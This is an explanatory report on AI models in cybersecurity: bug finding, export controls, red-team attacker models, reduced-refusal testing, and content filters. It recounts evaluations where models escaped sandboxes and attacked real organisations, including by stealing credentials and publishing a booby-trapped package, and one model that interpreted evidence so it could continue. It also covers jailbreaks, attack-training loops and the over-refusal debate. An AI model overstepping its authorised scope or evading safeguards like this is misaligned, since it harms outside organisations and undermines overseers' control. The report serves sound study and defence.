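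A proof of concept that only makes a program crash is often enough to confirm a flaw and check the repair. Showing how serious the flaw is can require more, up to a complete exploit. The CyberDualEval results suggest that the demonstration that best justifies an urgent repair also saves an intruder the most work.

### Scanners, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

The older tools automated separate parts of this work. SATAN and later scanners such as Nessus (1998) automated the search for known flaws. Metasploit, which the programmer H. D. Moore released in 2003, automated much of the work of proving that a flaw can be exploited. It collects exploits for known flaws in a common format, so a tester can try one without writing it. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and still publishes a free version.

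Cobalt Strike, which Raphael Mudge released in 2012, imitates what an intruder would do after breaking into a company's network, so the company can learn whether its staff and alarms notice. Criminals also value this realism. The section on how access escapes the gate covers the later crackdown on cracked copies.

With all these tools, people still had to do the hardest part. Somebody had to discover a flaw and write the exploit before Metasploit could include it. A shortage of skilled researchers therefore limited both attackers and defenders, but AI models have eased that shortage.

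### What AI models now find

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to the public. (The section on access tiers explains who is admitted to this and similar programmes.) By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model.

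Mythos Preview could also write exploits. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites. A fake bank site, for example, would have looked real. The library's developers have since patched the flaw. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks.

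Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June and published a new count in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the company counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software between April and October. The 129,000 includes flaws of every severity, while the earlier figure of 10,000 covers only serious ones, so the closest comparison is with the October figure of more than 33,000 flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, since only some of the partners answered its survey.

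The ability is no longer limited to one restricted model. By October, vetted security teams could use a successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also sells Claude Opus 5.5 to the general public, with filters that block most security work. When no filter blocks it, Opus 5.5 completes 34 of 50 tasks on a test of attack scenarios.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to selected customers on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing software. In Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla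 soon began to release fixes.

Accounts of the Linux result differ on whether the system discovered the flaws itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) says the system identified the 1,724 flaws, whereas Bot Mutiny's word "reproduced" suggests that many were already known. The difference matters because an exploit for a known flaw mainly threatens machines whose owners are slow to update. Some of the flaws evidently still needed attention, because OpenAI sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) ("OpenAI has presented GPT-6 Cyber"). Slashdot adds that the exploits gave administrator-level access and that at least ten techniques were new.

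OpenAI also reports results on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which an AI agent is given a real vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has to build a working exploit. The 898 tasks involve ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. When the benchmark came out in spring 2026, Mythos Preview led with working exploits for 157 tasks, or about 17%. In November, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. The November tests may have used different settings, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the spring result.

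GPT-6 Cyber also did well on software that an attacker would reach over a network. It exploited flaws in 40.3% of cases when testing web applications without seeing their code, against 32% for GPT-6 Astra. It also completed 95% of a set of tasks that OpenAI built from flaws in three widely used server programs. OpenAI now rates the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the top level of its risk scale.

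Irregular, an outside company, has measured a similar jump in OpenAI's general model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These challenges test how well a model finds flaws and proves them, but repairs have not sped up nearly as much.

### The patching bottleneck

A flaw that only a few experts could find might stay hidden for years. Once a widely available model can find it, an attacker may find it in the same week as the defender. The attacker can use it at once, but the defender has to confirm and report it, then wait for a patch and for users to install it. Faster finding therefore lengthens the time the flaw is dangerous, unless the later stages speed up too.

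Attackers can study a patch to learn where the flaw was while many users still run the old version. Finders therefore usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 analysis by Moody's, the credit-rating company.

There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, tracks Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If other defenders could find these flaws, attackers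 could too. However, some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list.

The same ledger shows that repairs are slow. In those eight weeks Anthropic added 11,813 findings, for a total of 37,966, and recorded 15 more fixes, for a total of 217. It had published details of only 7,349 findings. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained, and maintainers had received reports of 4,866 that the ledger did not yet list as fixed. He calls the result a "staggering failure".

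That verdict is too harsh for Glasswing as a whole. The ledger opened in May with 23,019 findings, the same number Anthropic gave then for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, so the ledger apparently leaves out what the partners found in their own code. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws in one Firefox release than the ledger's total. Anthropic also said in May that its business customers had used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A company can repair a flaw in its own code as soon as it finds one, whereas open-source projects depend on volunteers who first have to read a stranger's report.

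Garrity's figures are more convincing as a description of open-source software. By late May its maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said the number was low partly because the 90-day period had barely begun, and that it was probably missing some fixes. By November that period had long passed for the spring's reports. The ledger may still omit some repairs, since Garrity has traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

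Anthropic (2026) largely accepts the diagnosis. It wrote on 8 October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. The company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source code and manually reviewed about 6,000, and described itself as "bottlenecked" on the people needed to validate the rest. It launched a free scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings. Garrity objects that this moves the checking onto the volunteers whom Glasswing was meant to help, and cites Stenberg's experience with curl. But curl is only one project, and many people had already examined its code, so the reports may be more accurate for other projects.

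Security experts quoted by Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, also regard repair as the bottleneck. Schneier (2026), a well-known security writer, noted in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust while it withheld the details. Anthropic says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, keeping one model from the public does less to slow attackers than Anthropic suggests.

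AI could also speed up repair. Many of Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. The results need review, since the security company Veracode found that AI introduced a risky flaw in about 44% of coding tasks. Operators also have to install the patches, which in places such as power stations can mean stopping the machines.

So far attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. Garrity knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 CVEs, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in a file-sharing server. That count covers only published flaws, so it leaves out any that an attacker found independently and kept secret. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber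 five months later, though only for approved customers.

### AI in recorded attacks

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, assessed the use of AI in attacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, larger and more accurate. AI also makes fake messages more convincing. The report notes a trend of using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human direction.

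The report highlights two incidents from 2026. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June investigators described a laboratory in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products. The agents searched published research for new techniques, tried them in test environments and reported which ones escaped detection, as a security company does when it tests its own products.

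In GAO's account, neither incident involved a newly discovered software flaw. A second login step would probably have stopped much of the February attack. This fits the view of several experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that established security practice can control most of the danger. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that AI agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He pointed out that the warning included no explanation of how the takeover would work or how it would escape the police. But GAO's two examples come from industry reports of what attackers have been caught doing, which may lag behind what they can do.

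Attackers can use security agents that researchers have published. Shahriar and colleagues count 60 of 113 such agents as dual-use. They also found that offensive agents tend to act more independently than defensive ones, which means that published research has gone further in automating attack than in automating repair. Defensive agents often need a person's approval before they change anything, which is reasonable on a live network, where a wrong repair can shut down a service.

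### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments began to regulate attack tools well before AI models could write exploits. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member adds the agreed lists to its own law and decides which exports to license. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

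The definition of intrusion software covers software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. The lists control the systems that create, deliver or direct intrusion software and the technology (technical information) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and three co-authors argued in 2014 that the definitions would catch ordinary research and defensive tools. A researcher might need a licence to explain an exploit to a software maker in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google said it might have to request tens of thousands of licences. That year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship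 from a contest in Japan for demonstrating flaws in phones because of the legal complications.

The Commerce Department dropped its draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The exemption doesn't cover software that creates or directs intrusion software. American rules that took effect in March 2022 allow most such exports without an individual licence but restrict sales to government customers in some countries.

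Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect of the export controls. They gave governments some power over spyware companies. Italy withdrew a general export licence from the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016, and in 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. But a licensing system depends on what the licensing government wants. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved exports of the Pegasus spyware. The evidence that the controls harmed research consists mostly of individual cases from before the exemption, such as the contest in Japan.

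The lists also leave out software that anyone can freely obtain, such as the free version of Metasploit. Export controls are easier to apply to AI models that run on a company's own servers. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October Anthropic was offering a later Fable model to the public and a later Mythos model to vetted security teams.

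### Offences of supplying hacking tools

Some countries also punish the supply of tools within their borders. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) calls on its members to criminalise the supply of programs designed mainly for computer crime, with an exception for authorised testing.

Since October 2008, section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to supply a program intending that somebody will use it for a computer crime, or believing that somebody is likely to. The maximum sentence is two years. Researchers objected to the word "likely", because anyone who writes a popular security tool can expect some users to misuse it. Guidance for prosecutors partly addresses this objection. Under it, they should consider whether the tool was made only for crime, and whether it sells through legitimate channels and has wide legitimate use. The guidance does not bind the courts,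 so it protects authors less than an exemption in the Act would.

The known convictions are of people who sold to criminals. Adam Mudd was sentenced to two years in 2017 for offences that included supplying a program that customers used to knock websites offline. Goncalo Esteves was jailed in 2018 after running a service that let hackers check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. The attacker in GAO's June case had AI agents do similar work. There is no publicly known prosecution of the author of an established security tool.

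Section 202c of the German criminal code, which dates from August 2007, makes it an offence to prepare certain data crimes by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Several developers reacted at once. The author of KisMAC, a tool for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it in Germany, and the researcher Stefan Esser took exploit code off his website. A computer magazine tested the law by reporting the federal information security agency for directing readers to a password-cracking program, but prosecutors did not pursue the complaint.

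The Federal Constitutional Court removed much of the uncertainty in 2009. A security company's manager, a university teacher and a Linux user had challenged the offence, but the court declined to hear their complaints because they were not at risk under the law. It said the offence covers a program only if its author wrote or altered it with the intention of committing such crimes and there is outward evidence of that intention. The offence does not cover programs that are merely suitable for crime, which protects most dual-use tools.

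A general AI model would almost certainly be lawful in Germany by that test, since its maker did not build it for crime. The British test could apply more widely, because a company might believe that some customers are likely to misuse its model. In practice, prosecutors have pursued people who openly served criminals. Neither law requires a supplier to find out who its customers are.

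## Red-team models

The term "red-team model" can mean two things. An attacker model writes inputs that make another AI model misbehave, for instance by answering a request it should refuse. A reduced-refusal model is an ordinary model whose maker has trained it to refuse less or switched off its filters so that testers can see its full abilities.

### How an attacker model learns

A developer can ask people to try to break a chatbot, but people are slow and expensive. A training loop automates the search:

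1. The attacker, a language model, proposes an input.
2. The target, which is the model under test, answers it.
3. The judge, a classifier or another language model, scores the answer, for example from 0 for a proper refusal to 1 for a fully harmful answer.
4. The training program rewards the attacker for a high score by adjusting it so that similar inputs become more likely.

Most of the attacker's early inputs fail. Over thousands of rounds, it comes to produce mostly the kinds that succeed, without anyone needing to know why they work.

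In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used language models, some of them trained with rewards, to draw tens of thousands of offensive replies from a large chatbot. They also ran into a common fault of the loop: one attacker succeeded often, but most of its questions contained the same word. An attacker that repeats one trick leaves other weaknesses unexplored, so later loops often reward variety as well:

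reward = judge's score + w × novelty

Novelty measures how far an input differs from earlier ones, and the developer chooses its weight, w. If w is 0.5, an input that scores 0.9 but copies an old one (novelty 0) gets a total of 0.9, while a completely new input (novelty 1) that scores 0.6 gets 1.1.

The results can be no better than the judge. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes an open-source testing program that automates the first three steps, using one model to attack and another to judge. Its judge was right 92% of the time. In a test, a person can catch the wrong verdicts by reading the answers. In a training loop, they do more damage, because the attacker is rewarded for fooling the judge and may drift towards answers that only look harmful.

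AI models also vary in how they answer the same input, so AVISE lets users repeat each test. An attack that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of going unnoticed in a single test, but only about a 12% chance over twenty tests.

### A test suite that is also an attack tool

The loop produces a list of inputs that defeated the target model and an attacker model that can write more. The developer can train the target to refuse those inputs, then run the attacker model again to check whether the training worked. Anyone else with the list can use it against the target until the developer deploys the retrained version. Anyone with the attacker model can look for new inputs even after that.

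The attacks may also work on models that the attacker wasn't trained against. Developers train their models on much of the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, and some train a model on another model's answers, so different models can share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on small open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now old, and the gap between them shows that an attack won't always carry over, but someone who publishes an attacker can't assume that it threatens only the model it was trained against.

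### Four ways to release a red-team tool

| What the maker releases | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained attacker | They can test their own systems at once and check the maker's claims | A working tool that the maker cannot withdraw |
| Code without the trained weights (the numbers that training produces) | They can train an attacker against their own system | The method, if they can pay for the computing |
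| Results only | A warning that they cannot easily check | The knowledge that a weakness exists |
| Everything, but only to vetted testers | Full use for those whom the maker admits | Nothing, unless a tester leaks or misuses the tool |

Withholding an attacker model's weights protects people only if the weights are hard to replace, as they may be when the model took months to train. For a program such as AVISE, which anyone can download, withholding weights gives little protection because a capable general model can act as the attacker.

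Developers usually share their strongest reduced-refusal models only with vetted testers. OpenAI offers its own through a programme called Daybreak Red. The developer therefore also decides who may check its work. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

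### Whether open tools favour defenders

The case for openness starts with defenders' lack of good tools. Lempinen and colleagues want developers to find a system's weaknesses while building it, before malicious people do. They describe shortcomings in existing tools. One, for instance, relies on a fixed set of attacks, and another takes considerable skill to set up. They also note that the European Union's AI Act calls for adversarial testing, and a small company that has to test its product may not qualify for a vetted programme. Open code also lets outsiders check a claim that a model is safe.

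Their results partly support the argument. They tested nine recent models with an extended version of an existing attack, and all nine were vulnerable to some degree. Other researchers had already published the original attack, but the models' makers had not removed the weakness. A convenient test might have prompted the makers to try, but it would also have helped attackers choose which models to target.

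The case against openness is that AI flaws are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that a small code change often fixes a software flaw, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied one of them, slightly altered images that fool image classifiers, for more than a decade with little progress. Developers of open-weight models also cannot mitigate flaws in copies that people have already downloaded. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend more careful disclosure, possibly with longer delays before publication.

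This weakens the argument that Farmer and Venema made for SATAN. They could say that every flaw it reported came with a fix, so the tool's convenience helped administrators who acted. When there is no fix, publishing an attack helps defenders only by showing them where to add other protections, such as a filter around the model.

Sinha and colleagues count the large stock of shared tools among the strengths of ordinary cybersecurity and want AI testers to have the same. Their position is compatible with that of Lempinen and colleagues if publishers treat a tool differently from its findings. The case for delaying publication is strongest for new attacks on a widely used model that nobody can repair, because these help an attacker a great deal. Code that runs known attacks gives a capable attacker little that is new. Neither paper measures whether attackers or defenders gain more in practice.

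### Models with fewer refusals

Testers need reduced-refusal models because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model declines to write an exploit, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one, or what would happen if somebody got around the refusal.

OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. Its specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the standard model answered 1.5% and the version for vetted defenders 2%. With so few requests answered, a test of the standard model would mostly have measured its safeguards.

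Makers can reduce refusals to different degrees. They can switch off the classifiers that check requests and answers but leave the model unchanged, with the safety training that teaches it to decline some requests. They can use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training. Or they can train a model to accept more work of one kind, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Evaluators routinely test models with their safeguards disabled. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards and cautioned that the results do not show how the models perform in public use.

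### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that models under test had acted against outsiders. In every case the testers had deliberately switched off cyber safeguards.

OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on the ExploitGym benchmark. The test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal server from which the models could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its production database with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

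In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. Both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had begun to contain it before the two security teams were in contact.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open by mistake.

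- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

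The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

The company later searched 481 million transcripts and found only one other case as severe, from January, which it had missed in July. According to Muncaster, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable in that case. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the session running, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also found a route to the internet and broke into an outsider's machine, where it read one person's private information.

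AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several that they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI (2026), two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest came from another company's models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper, in which the institute reports that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

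Restricting who could use these models would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the users were the models' makers, a specialist contractor and a government institute, all of which any vetting scheme would admit. Filters on what the models could do would have helped more. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July, but the testers had switched such classifiers off to measure the models' abilities.

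### Faulty tests or faulty models

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' values. It reasoned that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. On 9 September it said this assessment had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

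Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points while changing the evidence in front of the model. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When the researchers showed the original run's output piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

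Both explanations probably hold. Anthropic says that a sealed environment would have prevented its incidents, which is plausible because its models used access that the environment left open. OpenAI's models, however, broke out of an environment that had no such opening, so the models' conduct matters even when testers have set up the environment correctly.

The field had also long neglected boundaries. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported the preparatory stage of a test. In ordinary security work, testers and clients use that stage to agree in writing which systems the testers may attack. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in bounds.

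### Isolation and monitoring

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and then changed how it runs them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules that the company follows and asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

The test normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Before the real test, the tester asks the model to try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to report if it succeeds. The tester also checks that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task tend to look for a way around it, as the early version of Opus 4.6 did.

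Every prompt must list the permitted targets and actions and give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access." If a misconfigured cable or server connects the model to the internet, the instruction remains clear, but the description becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as a simulation.

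During the test, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the run and alerts a person. The company tested several monitors on its past incidents and found that the new blocking ones catch such behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that judges actions is harder to mislead in this way.

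### Training a model to stay in scope

The remaining measure is to change the models. Anthropic suspects that training tasks which reward cheating contribute to this behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model would break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

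Newer models do better but still sometimes take harmful actions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do to a real company.

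OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the test, ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a difficult task and surrounds it with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a violation. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds when customers use the model, GPT-6 Cyber committed a violation in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

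The test measures only how often a model attacks an easy neighbouring target when its assigned target is hard. The improvement is relevant because this resembles what happened at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI trained for this situation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace as saying that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The result may therefore be less informative about situations that look different, such as an exercise with no permitted solution, where Anthropic's models did much worse.

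Even if a red-team model commits no violations in a thousand runs, its true violation rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Security teams may run such a model many thousands of times, and at a rate of 0.07% they would see about seven violations in every 10,000 runs, each of which could be a break-in at another company.

The test also does not check whether the permitted scope is legitimate. The user sets that scope, so a model that follows it perfectly will attack any system that a dishonest user lists as their own.

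## Filtering requests by their content

A provider cannot rely on users to describe their targets honestly, so it applies refusals and filters, called default safeguards, to every unverified user.

### What an unverified user meets

Large AI companies usually train their models to refuse unsafe requests and also run classifiers that check both requests and answers and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's classifiers also check the files, web pages and stored memories that the model reads during a task. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a document can therefore trigger a block even when the user's words were harmless.

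A filter can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer any request that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Users saw a notice when this happened. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal. False alarms do less harm under this arrangement, since a student with a harmless question about cells still gets a good answer. But a flagged attacker also gets any help that the weaker model does not refuse to give.

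### Why the gate depends on the default

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted organisations. Anyone who bypasses the safeguards on Fable 5 gets the same abilities without applying, however strict the vetting is.

A jailbreak is a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam warned in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* (2026) that such tests capture a single moment, while attackers keep adapting.

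A much narrower jailbreak led to export controls within three days. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

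Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed nothing unusual. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking the request on Fable 5 would have given no protection, since an attacker could have used any of the other eight. A default safeguard is useful only if it withholds something people can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

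### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories and has published what Fable 5's classifiers should do with each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
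| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic sets the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe, a precaution it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

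Security professionals do work in the high-risk category every day. Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier that checks only the text of a request cannot determine either.

### Who is asking, and why

Wybitul's question about viruses and antibodies could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and he finds that the usual safeguards can't reliably distinguish the two. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model removes it for everyone, including the researcher. Trained refusals and classifiers can take context into account, but users supply that context and can invent it. Making a model harder to jailbreak doesn't help, because the attacker can ask the same plain question as the researcher.

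When a researcher and an attacker ask the same question, the provider must either wrongly refuse the researcher (over-refusal) or wrongly answer the attacker (under-refusal). Under-refusal also makes decomposition attacks possible. A model would refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but an attacker can split the problem into ordinary-looking questions and combine the answers.

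Wybitul proposes refusing borderline requests by default and letting users unlock a category of answers by proving who they are. This would not make legitimate users worse off where a model already refuses, since they could verify themselves or accept the refusal as before, but it would burden every honest user who makes requests that the model now answers. He estimates that the burden would be small in biology, where requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share would probably be higher in cybersecurity, because checking code for flaws is part of ordinary programming.

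Wybitul proposes a design but has not tested it. The design still needs a classifier that can recognise a borderline request, so identity checks would supplement content filtering rather than replace it.

### Judging the content alone

Since users can lie, a provider could instead ignore everything they say about their purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* takes this approach. The researchers, most of whom work at Irregular, wrote two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for password files, download them and erase the logs. Only the introductions differed, but three leading models refused one version and complied with the other.

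The framework rates the technical substance of a request on five points:

- how much of an attack the model would complete by complying
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

The first rating rises as a request gets closer to an attack. Checking a program for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack, checking it for vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing an exploit contributes a lot. Finding vulnerable machines online and running the exploit against them almost completes the attack.

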